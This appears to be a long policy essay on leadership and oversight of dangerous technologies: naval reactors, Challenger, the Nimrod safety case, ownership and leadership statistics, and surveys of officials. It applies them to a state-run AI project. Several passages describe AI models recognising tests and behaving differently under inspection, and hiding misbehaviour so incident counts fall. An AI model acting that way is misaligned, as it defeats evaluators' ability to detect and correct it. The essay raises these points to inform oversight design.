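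Admiral Hyman Rickover insisted on choosing his officers himself. He interviewed every applicant, thousands in all, often rudely, and cared more about how they reasoned under pressure than about what they had memorized. Those he accepted spent about six months in a classroom and another six operating a real reactor on land, then had to pass further examinations before they could take charge of one at sea. The most relevant rule here is that the captain of an American nuclear submarine had to qualify too, so the person giving the orders also understood the reactor.

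Rickover was just as strict about information. His representatives at the shipyards and contractors reported to him without going through the managers they were watching. His headquarters staff had to send him a carbon copy of everything they typed, including drafts. He held posts in both the Navy and the Atomic Energy Commission, which made it very hard for either to overrule him.

When Admiral Hyman Rickover retired, President Reagan signed an order, which Congress later made law, preserving the structure of the naval nuclear propulsion program Rickover had led. The director must have a technical background and experience in naval nuclear propulsion, and serves for eight years, twice the length of a presidential term. States rarely make technical literacy a formal requirement for a command.

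Much of the program's record is secret, so outsiders mostly have to rely on its own account. The Navy lost the submarine *Thresher* with 129 people aboard in 1963. The official theory was that a leak led to a reactor shutdown and the crew couldn't restore power in time. Rickover's office afterwards changed its procedures to allow a faster restart. Rules that protected the reactor may therefore have contributed to the sinking. Rickover was also hard to hold to account because nobody could overrule him. In 1985, the Navy censured him for having accepted more than $60,000 worth of gifts from a submarine builder.

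The Soviet Navy also had state command and trained engineers, but its record was much worse than the US Navy's. A cooling failure on the submarine K-19 in 1961 killed eight of the crew within weeks, and an explosion during refueling near Vladivostok in 1985 killed ten people. Soviet leaders had rushed K-19 into service to catch up with the Americans. Rickover was willing to delay a ship, and he had enough support in Congress to keep his job when he did.

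Milton Shaw came from Rickover's program and had learned its physics and habits, but at the commission his job was to get a new kind of reactor built. One career is limited evidence, but it suggests that training doesn't guarantee good judgment about safety when the job rewards something else.

### Challenger

NASA's managers were mostly engineers too. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart on January 28, 1986, killing seven people, after hot gas burned past the rubber O-rings that sealed a joint in one of its booster rockets. The evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had advised against launching below 53°F because cold stiffened the rubber. The launch would be much colder than that. NASA's booster managers objected strongly. A senior Thiokol manager then asked the vice president for engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat,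 and Thiokol withdrew its objection. The presidential commission on the disaster found that the officials who gave final approval never heard of the dispute.

Feynman sat on the commission and wrote an appendix to its report about how NASA estimated risk. Managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it at about 1 in 100. In the appendix, *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, he points out that the managers' figure meant NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose one.

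NASA had no such record. Challenger's last flight was the program's 25th. If the risk of losing a shuttle was 1 in 100 per flight, as the engineers estimated, the chance of 24 successes in a row was 0.99²⁴, or 79%. If it was 1 in 100,000, as the managers estimated, the chance was almost 100%. The successes were only about 1.3 times as likely under the managers' estimate, so they were very weak evidence for it. To confirm that estimate with 95% confidence, NASA would have needed about 300,000 flights without a loss. The program eventually flew 135 missions and lost two shuttles.

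It would be too simple to say that the engineers knew and the managers didn't. Estimates of the chance that the main engines would cause a failure varied widely among technical people:

| Who made the estimate | Chance of failure |
|---|---|
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |
| Engineers at the manufacturer, Rocketdyne | 1 in 10,000 |
| Engineers at NASA's Marshall center | 1 in 300 |
| Independent engineer consulting for NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |

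The highest expert estimate was 100 to 200 times the lowest. The lowest came from the company that built the engines, so a NASA administrator who had asked only that company would have been reassured.

Feynman was not a rocket engineer, but he formed his own view through arithmetic, access to the records and conversations with people who worked on the engines. He found that the engines had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of running, with 13 of those failures in the first half. He thought there might reasonably be at least one more surprise in the next 250,000 seconds. Each engine ran for about 500 seconds per mission, so he put the chance at around 1 in 500 per engine per flight, before counting known problems that nobody had fixed.

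He also described how the standards had slipped. Earlier flights had come back with O-rings partly eroded, although the design allowed for no erosion. In one case the erosion reached a third of the depth at which a ring had failed in a test, and officials called this a safety factor of three. Feynman thought the erosion showed that something was wrong that nobody understood. Officials used each flight that returned safely to justify the next. A mathematical model of the erosion made this reasoning seem more respectable, but it relied on a curve fitted to scattered data, with some points at twice the predicted value and others at half.

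The sociologist Diane Vaughan later argued that engineers and managers had together come to accept the damage through a series of steps that each looked reasonable, a process she called the normalization of deviance. In her account, the managers did not knowingly break rules. If she is right, having more engineers among the managers would not have helped much.

The shuttle program's flight software did resist the decline. A separate group treated the programmers as adversaries and tested their work as a suspicious customer would. An error found at that stage was a serious matter, and there had been only about six. Managers had recently suggested cutting these tests because they were expensive and seldom found errors.

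### The Nimrod safety case

On September 2, 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a reconnaissance plane based on a 1940s airliner design, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refueling in the air. All 14 people aboard died. Fuel had probably overflowed and reached a very hot pipe in a part of the plane with no fire suppression system. Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, led the official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

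Regulations introduced in 2002 required a safety case for every type of military aircraft, and the Nimrod's was supposed to find this sort of hazard. Three organizations with many engineers were involved. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, did most of the work. A project team at the Ministry of Defence managed the contract and completed the last stage. The research company QinetiQ served only as an independent adviser, checking the work of the other two.

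In the Nimrod safety case, BAE left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified", including the hot pipe (hazard H73). At the handover, it did not tell its customer how much was unfinished. The ministry's team had given the job to a fairly junior person, failed to read the reports carefully and later rated H73 "tolerable". QinetiQ approved the work without having read any of the reports. In the executive summary of *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, Haddon-Cave accuses the ministry's team of having "outsourced its thinking". The officer who signed the safety case had since been promoted, according to *Normalisation of Deviance* in the London Review of Books.

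Haddon-Cave blames a widespread belief that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years, which reduced the safety case to paperwork. In a later speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017), he adds that the handover took place during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon. The crews and mechanics at the Nimrod's home base had no part in writing the document, and very few knew it existed. He also mentions consultants who wrote safety cases without ever visiting the aircraft and padded them to justify the invoice.

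Haddon-Cave wanted to retain safety cases, but with the armed forces writing their own, keeping them short and calling them "risk cases", so that nobody would start by assuming safety. UK MAA's *5 Years on from Haddon-Cave* (2014) records that the government accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations, though not the new name, and set up a Military Aviation Authority in April 2010. A campaign site, *Formal notifications of systemic airworthiness failings*, disputes his account of the causes, saying he ignored failures going back to the 1980s and so blamed the wrong officers.

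The people who approved the Nimrod's safety case could have done better by reading the reports and asking why so many hazards were still open, which required no deeper knowledge of aircraft. An official with modest training could do the same with an AI safety case. But it would take more than modest training to notice that a hazard marked "closed" should still be open, and an AI developer could close a hazard in good faith based on tests that the model had recognized as tests.

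### What the inquiries leave out

Most of this evidence comes from cases where something went wrong, which can make warnings look more reliable than they are. An inquiry into a disaster nearly always finds a person who gave a warning and a manager who ignored it, which suggests that managers should listen, but nobody holds an inquiry into the warnings that came to nothing. Consider a hypothetical program in which 1% of flights end in disaster, and an engineer objects before 90% of the disasters and 20% of the safe flights. Investigators would find an ignored warning behind nine disasters in ten, but a manager who received a warning would face a 4.3% chance of disaster, because nearly all the objections precede safe flights.

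That is still more than four times the usual risk, and enough to justify a delay if delaying does little harm, but the figure does make the manager's position easier to understand. A way of telling good warnings from bad ones would help most, and technical literacy should make that easier. A manager who understood O-rings could have asked what happened to rubber below 53°F, which Feynman later demonstrated on television with a clamp and a glass of iced water.

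Successful programs are less well documented than failures. Historians have studied Rickover because he was powerful and peculiar, but there must be competent, dull programs that nobody has written about. Secrecy distorts the sample further by hiding failures. People might still believe that infected meat caused the 1979 Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak if two pathologists had obeyed orders.

With those limits, the cases don't support the idea that putting a technically qualified person in charge is enough. Slotin, Seaborg, Shaw, the booster managers and the commanders at Sverdlovsk all had relevant training. Groves and the officer at Oak Ridge showed that deep expertise wasn't always necessary, though both could rely on specialists who broadly agreed. Rickover had expertise, direct access to bad news and the power to delay, and he stayed long enough to live with the results of his decisions.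 One program isn't enough to tell how much each of these contributed.

The histories are even less conclusive about who should hold command. Private companies built the shuttle's boosters, wrote most of the Nimrod's safety case and ran Rocky Flats, all under government supervision, and neither the companies nor their government supervisors performed well. Statistical comparisons of public and private operators address that question better. The cases do show that a state in command can also control the evidence about its own failures, as several of these states did.

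### Reactor physics and alignment

The organizational failures would carry over easily to AI. A company or a government could treat each model that caused no catastrophe as proof that the next would be safe. But it would be in a better position than NASA if it found out why earlier models misbehaved and fixed the cause. Independent testers could sign a safety case they hadn't read. Staff could learn that their careers depended on reporting good news.

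The technical side, on which Rickover's success depended, carries over to AI much less well. Physicists describe a reactor by *k*, the average number of further fissions that each fission causes. The reaction dies out if *k* is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. About 0.65% of the neutrons from uranium-235 appear only after a delay, often of several seconds. If *k* rises to 1.001 in a typical water-cooled reactor, the power takes about a minute to grow by a factor of 2.7, which leaves time to respond. Without the delayed neutrons, it would grow about 22,000-fold in one second. Designers therefore know that the dangerous region begins at a *k* of about 1.0065, and they can calculate how far a reactor is from it. Slotin's plutonium core crossed the corresponding threshold when his screwdriver slipped.

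Alignment has no equivalent of *k*. Nobody can measure how close a model is to pursuing the wrong aim, or calculate which change in training would make it do so. Even the ignition problem was easier in this respect, because the physicists knew which two quantities to compare and could deliberately overstate the dangerous one. Alignment researchers can't be conservative in the same way because they don't know what to overstate.

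Rickover could examine his officers because his questions had known answers. A similar examination for the head of an AI project could cover how developers train and test models, what has gone wrong so far and how to spot a weak safety case. It could not show that the candidate would recognize a misaligned system more capable than any that exists, since the examiners couldn't reliably do so themselves. The head of an AI project would also have less reason to trust test results than a captain had to trust a reactor's instruments, because a model, unlike a reactor, may behave differently when it is being inspected.

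AI has some advantages over reactors and rockets. Testers can run the same model 10,000 times at little cost and look inside it while it runs. But most of the accidents in these histories were limited in extent. The shuttle flew again, the Navy changed its procedures after *Thresher*, and Britain got its aviation authority three and a half years after the fire. Each reform required time for an inquiry and people who still had the power to act on its findings. A state that took command of AI could copy the reforms in advance, but it couldn't count on the same chance to learn from an accident.

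## Statistical studies of public ownership, expert leadership and safety

Histories of dangerous technology are mostly about accidents. Statistical studies also include plants and programs that had none, so they can estimate how much more often one kind of owner or leader gets things wrong. The main studies compare power plants, water utilities, hospitals and federal programs. They mostly measure small failures or general performance, because there are too few disasters to compare.

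All of these studies have a selection problem, because nobody assigns owners or leaders at random. A difference between two groups of hospitals, for example, may come from whatever led each hospital to choose its leader.

### Public and private facilities under the same laws

American clean air and drinking water laws apply to public bodies as well as companies, so researchers can compare how well each complies. *When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro, 2015) used federal records on 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals from 2000 to 2011, and on 4,277 water utilities from 2010 to 2013. Governments owned 11% of the power plants, 18% of the hospitals and 89% of the utilities. The comparison adjusted for the state, the year, the type of facility, the facility's recent violations, and the surrounding county's income and unemployment.

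Public power plants and hospitals were about 9% more likely than private ones to break air pollution rules in a given year, and about 20% more likely to be serious violators. Public water utilities had 14% more health violations (such as too much of a contaminant in the water) and 29% more monitoring violations (such as failing to take samples or report the results) than private ones. These differences are small in absolute terms. The extra health violations come to about one per utility every 50 years.

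Konisky and Teodoro think the reasons are political. A company can usually pass the price of a new filter on to its customers, but a city's water department needs elected politicians to approve higher rates. Punishment also works less well on a public body, since the public pays the fine and the regulator can't realistically close the city's only water supply. Regulators were about 20% less likely to fine public power plants and hospitals than private ones for breaking the air rules. They were also slightly less likely to impose other penalties on public facilities, but those differences could be due to chance.

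The higher violation rates could be a selection effect if governments tend to own facilities that are harder to run. A public hospital, for example, may have an old boiler and poor patients because no company wanted to take them on. The county figures capture only part of this, and Konisky and Teodoro didn't follow individual facilities as they changed from one kind of owner to the other. When they extended the air comparison to every type of facility in the federal records, the difference was no longer statistically significant. An earlier study of water systems by Wallsten and Kosec concluded that ownership made little difference, although Konisky and Teodoro argue that its results broadly agree with theirs after allowing for differences in method. Konisky cautioned against simplistic conclusions in Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental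 regulations* (2015).

About 30% of Argentina's municipalities privatized their water services in the 1990s. *Water for Life* (Galiani, Gertler and Schargrodsky, 2005) found that child mortality then fell by about 8% in those municipalities relative to the rest. But much of the benefit probably came from investment in connecting more homes, and a well-funded public utility could have made the same investment.

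For a central AI project, the leniency is probably more worrying than the violation rates. Konisky and Teodoro point out that the Environmental Protection Agency could hardly threaten to put the US Navy out of business. A regulator would have even less power over a project that the president had called vital to national security. Public utilities also did worst at sampling and reporting, which regulators rely on to find problems.

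### Reactors before and after a sale

Critics of private AI projects worry that the profit motive leads to carelessness, and the American nuclear industry provides a partial test of this. From the late 1990s, as states deregulated their electricity markets, utilities with regulated prices handed over about half of the reactors to independent companies that sold power on the open market. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman 2014) found that safety improved after these sales. Most of the sellers were also private companies, so this is evidence about the effect of a stronger profit motive, not about state ownership.

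Her method, difference-in-differences, takes the change in a reactor's record after it is sold and subtracts the change over the same years at reactors that kept their owners. This removes permanent differences between plants and any improvement shared by all of them. State legislation largely determined which reactors were sold and when, so there was less room for selection bias than if each owner had decided whether to sell.

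The table gives estimates from an earlier version of the paper, a chapter of Hausman (2013), *Essays in Energy and Environmental Economics*. The sold reactors also ran more of the time, which gave them more opportunity for accidents, so the last column shows the change for a given amount of running.

| Type of event | Change after a sale | 95% range | Change for a given amount of running |
|---|---|---|---|
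| Unplanned shutdowns and power changes | −17% | −36% to +6% | −28% |
| Fires | −46% | −77% to +25% | −54% |
| Serious enforcement actions | −35% | −60% to +6% | −42% |

The ranges are wide because the events are rare. For example, an average reactor had a fire about once in 14 years. All three ranges include zero, so the figures are better evidence against a large deterioration than for an improvement. The reductions in shutdowns and enforcement actions become statistically significant when the analysis adjusts for how much the reactors ran.

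Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, repeated the analysis of unplanned shutdowns after correcting what they considered problems in the data and method. They found a much smaller effect, which was not statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman (2019) responded to their criticisms in *Comment*. A result that depends on two years is weak evidence that private operators became safer, but it doesn't suggest that they became more dangerous.

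Selection could still have affected the result through the timing of the sales. In 1996–98, the reactors that companies later sold were running at 70% of capacity, compared with 82% for the others, mainly because of long outages at a few plants. Enforcement actions against the reactors later sold had also been increasing. Troubled plants often recover under any owner, and a difference-in-differences estimate of the sale's effect can include that recovery.

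If safety did improve, profit may be the reason. A reactor is expensive to build but cheap to run, so its owner loses a lot of money when it is idle. A regulated utility could often charge its customers for replacement power, but an independent company had to bear that cost, so it had more reason to prevent breakdowns. Hausman notes that this incentive may not extend to hazards that don't interrupt production, such as poor storage of spent fuel, unless the regulator notices them and can shut the plant. Similarly, an AI company has a commercial reason to fix a model that deletes customers' files, but much less reason to look for a hidden aim that doesn't affect sales.

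Benson (2019), in *Unbundling the Atom*, studied reactors around the world and found that deregulation's effect on their reliability varied widely by country, with the clearest successes in the United States and Canada. Reliability is not the same as safety, but the variation is a reason not to expect one country's experience to apply to another country or industry.

### Political appointees and career managers

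A government that took control of an AI project would have to choose between political appointees and career civil servants to run it. *Testing Pendleton's Premise* (Lewis, 2007) compared the two using scores that the George W. Bush administration gave 614 federal programs. Agencies and White House budget examiners together answered 25 to 30 yes-or-no questions about each program to produce a score out of 100, with half the weight on results and the rest on purpose, planning and management.

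The heads of the bureaus that ran these programs had quite different backgrounds:

| | Career managers | Senate-confirmed appointees |
|---|---|---|
| Had worked in the bureau before | 71% | 25% |
| Had managed in the private sector | 4% | 46% |
| Average time in the job | 38 months | 20 months |
| Average program score | 69.6 | 63.5 |

Lewis found that programs run by appointees scored 5 to 6 points lower, after allowing for the programs' type and size and the politics of their creation. The difference is modest, about enough to move a program from the 10th percentile to the 5th. It was no longer statistically significant when he used the government's broad grades, such as "effective" and "adequate", instead of the scores.

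Presidents may send appointees to the programs that are hardest to run, which would bias the comparison. Lewis tried to correct for this by modeling who got each job as well as how the program scored. He found no sign that selection had distorted his estimate, but a test like this can easily miss a distortion. His results also count against the possibility that appointees deliberately undermined programs they disliked. In that case, the gap should have been widest among programs that Democrats had created while controlling both Congress and the presidency, but the gap grew when Lewis removed those programs.

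The scores may also be biased. *Administrative Reform, Political Ideology, and Bureaucratic Effort* cites evidence that liberal agencies and programs fared worse in the reviews. The administration also had a reason to score its own appointees generously. If it did, the true gap would be larger than the measured one. The scores do not measure safety, and a program could earn a good one by having clear goals and tidy management.

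*The Consequences of Presidential Patronage for Federal Agency Performance* (Gallo and Lewis, 2010) extended the work to 1,016 programs and compared appointees who had come from the president's campaign or party with other appointees and career professionals. Programs under the campaign and party appointees scored lower than those under either of the other groups. Performance therefore seems to depend on why an appointee was chosen, and not just on whether a program is run by a political appointee.

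Forecasts are a more objective measure than these scores because anyone can later compare them with what happened. Lewis describes research on American states' revenue forecasts which found that the most accurate agencies had either an appointed director with career staff or a career director with staff who could be dismissed at will. This gives some support to putting an official in charge of independent specialists, although revenue forecasters learn every year how wrong their last forecast was, and people judging alignment may not get that feedback.

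### Doctors in charge of hospitals

A manager can spend years in a bureau without learning the science behind its work, so experience there isn't the same as technical knowledge. Hospitals allow a clearer comparison because some chief executives have medical degrees and others don't. Goodall (2011), in *Physician-leaders and hospital performance*, looked up the leaders of the 100 top-ranked American hospitals in each of three specialties: cancer, digestive disorders, and heart care and surgery. She used scores that *U.S. News & World Report* compiled from death rates, resources, patient safety and a survey of doctors.

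Hospitals run by physicians scored 8 to 9 points higher on a 100-point scale, about two-thirds of a standard deviation. Among the cancer hospitals, 33 of the top 50 had physician leaders, compared with 18 of the next 50. Goodall says this doesn't prove doctors make better leaders. The best hospitals may seek out physicians to run them, or physicians may prefer to work there.

An example with invented scores shows how easily that could happen. Suppose that a hospital's leader has no effect on its quality. Ten famous cancer hospitals score 65, and the other 90 score 24. All ten famous hospitals choose physicians as leaders, as do 41 of the others. The 51 hospitals with physician leaders then average 32 and the 49 without average 24, close to the averages of 31.6 and 23.6 in Goodall's data. The standard deviation among the physician-led hospitals would be about 16, almost exactly what she found.

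The relationship between physician leadership and hospital scores held when Goodall used ranks instead, and when she kept only hospitals that appeared in just one specialty's list, so ten famous hospitals can't be the whole explanation. But hospitals lower on the list could also have chosen physician leaders because the hospitals were already good. Her sample also contains no ordinary hospitals. At the time, physicians ran only about 235 of the 6,500 hospitals in the United States, so the physician-run hospitals in her data were an unusual group. The survey of doctors is another weakness, because doctors may think better of a hospital run by a doctor.

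Tasi, Keswani and Bozic (2019), in *Does Physician Leadership Affect Hospital Quality, Operational Efficiency, and Financial Performance?*, later studied 115 large American hospitals. Those with physician leaders had higher quality ratings and used their beds more fully, but did no better financially. Like Goodall, they compared hospitals at a single point in time using the same magazine's ratings, so the study repeats Goodall's finding without removing the selection problem.

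A better study would follow the same hospitals as their leaders change, comparing those that replaced a manager with a doctor against similar ones that replaced a manager with another manager. This would remove any lasting advantage of the famous hospitals, but a board might still appoint a doctor after a scandal, just before the hospital would have improved anyway. Changes caused by a leader's sudden death or illness are more useful because nobody chooses when they happen, although the board still chooses the successor. A law requiring some hospitals to appoint doctors from a certain date would also remove the board's choice of successor, and would be useful if lawmakers had not picked those hospitals for their performance.

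### Subject knowledge, management and independence

A leader with technical knowledge usually has other advantages too. The physicians who ran hospitals in Goodall's study had medical training, and most reported clinical experience, but many had probably also managed departments first. Goodall had no consistent information on how long they had practiced, and she could not tell whether they made better decisions or just found it easier to recruit good doctors and win their respect.

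Some evidence suggests that subject knowledge and management training work best together. *Healthy Business?* (Bloom, Lemos, Sadun and Van Reenen, 2020) studied hospitals in nine countries and found better management and fewer deaths from heart attacks at those close to universities that taught both medicine and business. Hospitals close to a university that taught only one of the two did not see the same benefit. Hospitals can't easily move closer to a university, which reduces one kind of selection bias, but such universities tend to be in large, prosperous cities, which could explain some of the difference.

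Lewis's data separate these advantages somewhat better. Programs scored 4 to 6 points higher if the bureau's head had worked there before. Another ten months in the job was associated with a further 2 to 2.5 points, and the benefit ran out only after about seven to ten years. Management experience in the private sector or elsewhere in government made no measurable difference, and managers with a doctorate did no better than those without one. People who had worked in Congress or the White House got higher marks for giving a program a clear purpose and design, but not for its results.

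Independence had the largest effect. Programs whose bureau heads served fixed terms scored 11 to 12 points higher, about twice the gap between appointees and career managers. But only about 7% of the programs had such heads, and Congress may grant fixed terms mostly to bureaus whose work is easier to measure or less controversial. The estimates for experience and time in the job are also uncertain, because they became smaller and less precise when Lewis controlled for differences between departments.

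Admiral Rickover's successors must all have a technical background and experience in the program, and serve a fixed eight-year term, so the Navy's record can't show which of these matters most. For an AI project, Lewis's results favor someone who has worked with the researchers and will stay for years over a celebrated executive from another industry. They don't show whether that person would also need to understand alignment research, because neither a doctorate nor time in a bureau measures technical literacy.

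### A hazard with no accident record

Even for nuclear power, which has had several disasters, researchers can't directly measure how ownership affects the worst accidents. American reactors ran for about 1,442 reactor-years between 1996 and 2009 without a meltdown. The international guideline is no more than one accident that damages the core per 10,000 reactor-years. The chance of no such accident during the period was 87% if the true risk was at that limit, and 93% if it was half the limit. Since a clean record was likely either way, researchers can't tell from it whether a change of owner doubled or halved the risk.

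Researchers therefore count smaller events, assuming that whatever prevents those also prevents disasters. These counts can miss changes in severity. If the number of accidents halves while the average damage triples, total damage rises by 50%, but a study that only counted accidents would report a great improvement. *Reassessing the safety of nuclear power* (2015) found that nuclear accidents were becoming less frequent but more severe. It also estimated a 50% chance of an accident at least as costly as Fukushima every 60 to 150 years.

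There are records of minor AI incidents, but not of the catastrophe people most fear, a loss of control over a system more capable than its overseers. Minor incidents are a worse guide to the risk of catastrophe in AI than in nuclear power, because a model, unlike a reactor, can learn to avoid the events that inspectors count. If training teaches a model to misbehave only when nobody can tell, the count will fall while the danger remains. A statistical comparison of public and private AI projects could then favor whichever group's models were better at hiding misbehavior, even if that group was no safer.

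The studies are more useful for the routine part of AI safety, such as running tests on schedule, reporting the results and fixing known faults. They give some reason to expect a government operator to do this slightly worse than a company under the same rules, and to escape penalties more often. They also give some reason to prefer a leader who knows the organization and is hard to fire.

Most of the differences these studies found are much smaller than those people often assume for AI. The earlier example of a central project gave a 3% risk of disaster under a good leader and 30% under a bad one, a tenfold difference. Reactor fires fell by only about half after a sale, and there may have been no real effect. Hausman estimated that workers' exposure to radiation fell more, by as much as 93% for a given amount of running, but the estimate is so imprecise that this fall could also be due to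 chance. Leadership could matter far more in a project where one decision to continue or stop might be irreversible. But these studies give no reliable evidence of a tenfold difference, so anyone who assumes one has to justify it from how alignment works.

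## Surveys and experiments on how officials and outsiders judge technical evidence

To study whether people can tell good technical evidence from bad, researchers have asked them what they know, or given them evidence with a question that has a right answer and counted how many got it right. These studies are more direct than looking at credentials, because a doctorate or ten years in a bureau doesn't show whether someone has this skill. Officials made many mistakes, even though most of the evidence was far simpler than what an AI company publishes about a new model.

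### AI experts and the basic ideas of alignment

An official looking for an adviser on alignment might start with someone who works on machine learning. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey of 111 people with graduate training or work experience in machine learning, most of them academics. Respondents rated their familiarity with eight terms, four of them from alignment research, on a scale from "never heard of it" to "know it well". The table's last column gives the share who had never heard of a term or had only heard of it.

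| Term | Meaning | Unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | making AI systems reliably pursue human values and interests | 33% |
| Scalable oversight | supervising systems as they become more capable than people | 58% |
| Instrumental convergence | the tendency of agents with different goals to seek the same things, such as self-preservation | 63% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | the idea that AI should do what people would want if they were wiser and better informed | 77% |
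| Logistic regression | a basic statistical method | 2% |
| Markov random fields | a specialized kind of statistical model | 41% |

Field writes in the abstract that only 21% of respondents had heard of instrumental convergence, but 21% is the share who said they knew it well or fairly well.

Instrumental convergence is one of the main reasons to fear that a misaligned system would resist being switched off, so an adviser who has never come across it is missing part of the argument. But people can understand the idea without knowing the term, and 51% of respondents agreed that drives for self-preservation and control would emerge in sufficiently advanced AI.

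Respondents who knew the terms were somewhat more worried. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that people overstate catastrophic risks was −0.23, so familiarity accounted for about 5% of the variation in that opinion. The difference was larger on some questions. Among those who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, 15% agreed that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest.

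Field suggests that some skepticism about AI risk comes from unfamiliarity with the research rather than disagreement with it. The causation could also run the other way, since people who worry about AI have more reason to read about it. A handful of the respondents were safety researchers, who knew the terms better and were much less likely to call the risks overstated. They alone could account for much of the correlation between familiarity and concern. Only about 10% of the people Field invited took part.

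The survey also included a small experiment in which each respondent read one of four short texts: three warnings about technology, including an excerpt from Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, and a news article about preventing the misuse of AI. Opinions moved slightly toward concern, but the change could have been due to chance. A few minutes of reading may be too little to change an expert's mind, though a busy official may not spend much longer on a memo.

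### What officials say they know

Surveys of officials mostly measure how well informed they feel. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of 524 elected officials from American counties, cities and townships in 2022 and another 504 in 2023. Across both surveys, 52% said they would not feel adequately informed to make decisions about AI, and 30% said they would. ChatGPT came out between the surveys, and support for government regulation of AI rose from 56% to 74%. Many of these officials therefore supported regulating AI without feeling informed enough to make decisions about it, which is reasonable if they expected someone else to work out the details.

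YouGov surveyed more than 100 British members of Parliament in 2023. Appraise's *MP survey 2023* (2023) reports that 23% felt they understood what AI meant for citizens and society, and Carter's *Only 6% of MPs Confident in Existing UK Regulators to Govern AI* reports that 69% lacked confidence in the existing regulators' expertise.

Both surveys are old by the standards of AI, and officials have since had more practice with it. Most of the 40 Ohio legislators who answered a poll in March 2026 used AI in their work, according to Axios' *Ohio lawmakers use AI, but are unsure how to regulate it* (2026). The newsletter *A State of the Art Welcome* cites a survey in which the share of American legislative staff using AI rose from 20% in 2024 to 44% in 2025. Drafting letters with a chatbot will teach people something about its mistakes, but not how a developer tests it for deception.

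People's confidence in their own knowledge is also a poor guide to how much they know. *Objective Measurement of AI Literacy* (2025) cites research in which people's ratings of their own knowledge often had little or no correlation with their test scores. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of ways to measure competence with AI, also found limited agreement between self-ratings and test scores, and Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) report a similar mismatch in *How to Assess AI Literacy*. If the correlation were 0.2, about 56% of the people who rated themselves above the median would score above the median on the test, so a minister who picked the most confident half of the staff would do little better than by choosing at random.

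*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of public opinion, counted people as having high knowledge if they correctly answered three factual questions, whose answers were face recognition, Anthropic and deepfakes. An official could get all three right without knowing what a false positive is. A test of technical literacy would instead give officials some results and ask what conclusions follow from those results. Researchers have given officials tests of this kind on subjects other than AI.

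### Data that contradicts an official's views

Politicians often have an opinion before they see any data. In *The Role of Evidence in Politics* (2017), Baekgaard, Christensen and colleagues gave 954 Danish city councilors small tables of invented figures and asked which of two providers had performed better. In one table, 107 parents were satisfied with the first school and 32 were dissatisfied, while 47 were satisfied with the second and 9 were dissatisfied. The first school had more satisfied parents, but the second had a higher satisfaction rate (84% against 77%).

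When the tables called the providers A and B, between 73% and 77% of the councilors answered correctly, and their politics made no significant difference. Other councilors saw the same figures with the providers labeled public and private, a distinction that Danish politicians often argue about. In this group, 84% to 98% of those whose opinions the figures supported answered correctly, compared with only 38% to 61% of those whose opinions the figures contradicted most. The lowest of these rates was worse than guessing would produce.

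Baekgaard and colleagues expected more evidence to reduce this bias. In another experiment, they gave councilors one, three or five rows of figures, all favoring the same provider. Their estimates imply that when one row favored the private provider, 77% of the strongest supporters of private services answered correctly, as did about half of the strongest supporters of public services. With five rows, the shares were 92% and 42%. The extra rows mainly helped people who already agreed with the answer. The bias also seemed to grow with more rows when the public provider did better, but that increase could have been due to chance.

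A sample of 1,006 Danish citizens showed much the same bias as officeholders, so holding office didn't seem to reduce it. *Motivated reasoning and policy information* found politicians more resistant than the general public to attempts to reduce such biases.

An official who has promised to beat China to AGI may likewise misread a test result that supports pausing, and a longer report won't necessarily help. The Danish experiment is a limited guide to that situation, because its extra rows only repeated the pattern and the councilors had nobody to ask. An adviser who pointed out the percentages might have quickly corrected most of the mistakes.

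The staff who give such advice have biases too. In *Biased Policy Professionals*, Banuri, Dercon and Gauri (2019) ran a similar experiment with 2,878 employees of the World Bank and Britain's Department for International Development. Some saw a table about whether a cream cured skin rashes, and others saw the same numbers presented as evidence about whether a higher minimum wage raised the incomes of the poor. The correct answer required comparing rates across the whole table, and 65% answered correctly about the cream but only 45% about the minimum wage.

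Political opinions explain only part of that difference. Employees with extreme views on inequality were 6 to 7 percentage points less likely than neutral ones to read unwelcome data correctly, but the gap between the two topics was 20 points. The minimum wage question was also harder to picture, since it involved local jurisdictions, barriers to migration and mobile capital, so it may have confused some people.

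Employees with degrees in economics or development were more accurate on both questions, but the gap in accuracy between the questions was no smaller for them. Specialists in poverty did no better than anyone else on the minimum wage question. This is some evidence that training helps people read data in general but does not reduce their bias on subjects they care about.

The wording of a choice mattered even more. Banuri and colleagues described a disease that would infect 12,000 people, and two treatments. One had a certain result, while the other had a one-in-three chance of saving everyone and otherwise saved nobody. When the description gave the number of people who would be saved, 22% chose the gamble, compared with 65% when it gave the number who would die. Similarly, an adviser could describe a test as catching 60% of misaligned models or as missing 40% of them, so an official should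 probably see both figures.

Banuri and colleagues then tested the effect of discussion. At a retreat, 81 economists from the British department answered alone in the morning, and most answered again in pairs in the afternoon. Accuracy on the minimum wage question rose by 12%, although seeing the question a second time may have helped. Discussion did not reduce the effect of wording on the disease question. The researchers think this is because the minimum wage question has an answer that one partner can point out to the other, whereas the disease question depends on how much risk people prefer to take. A committee considering an AI model would face both kinds of problem.

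### What officials notice in a study

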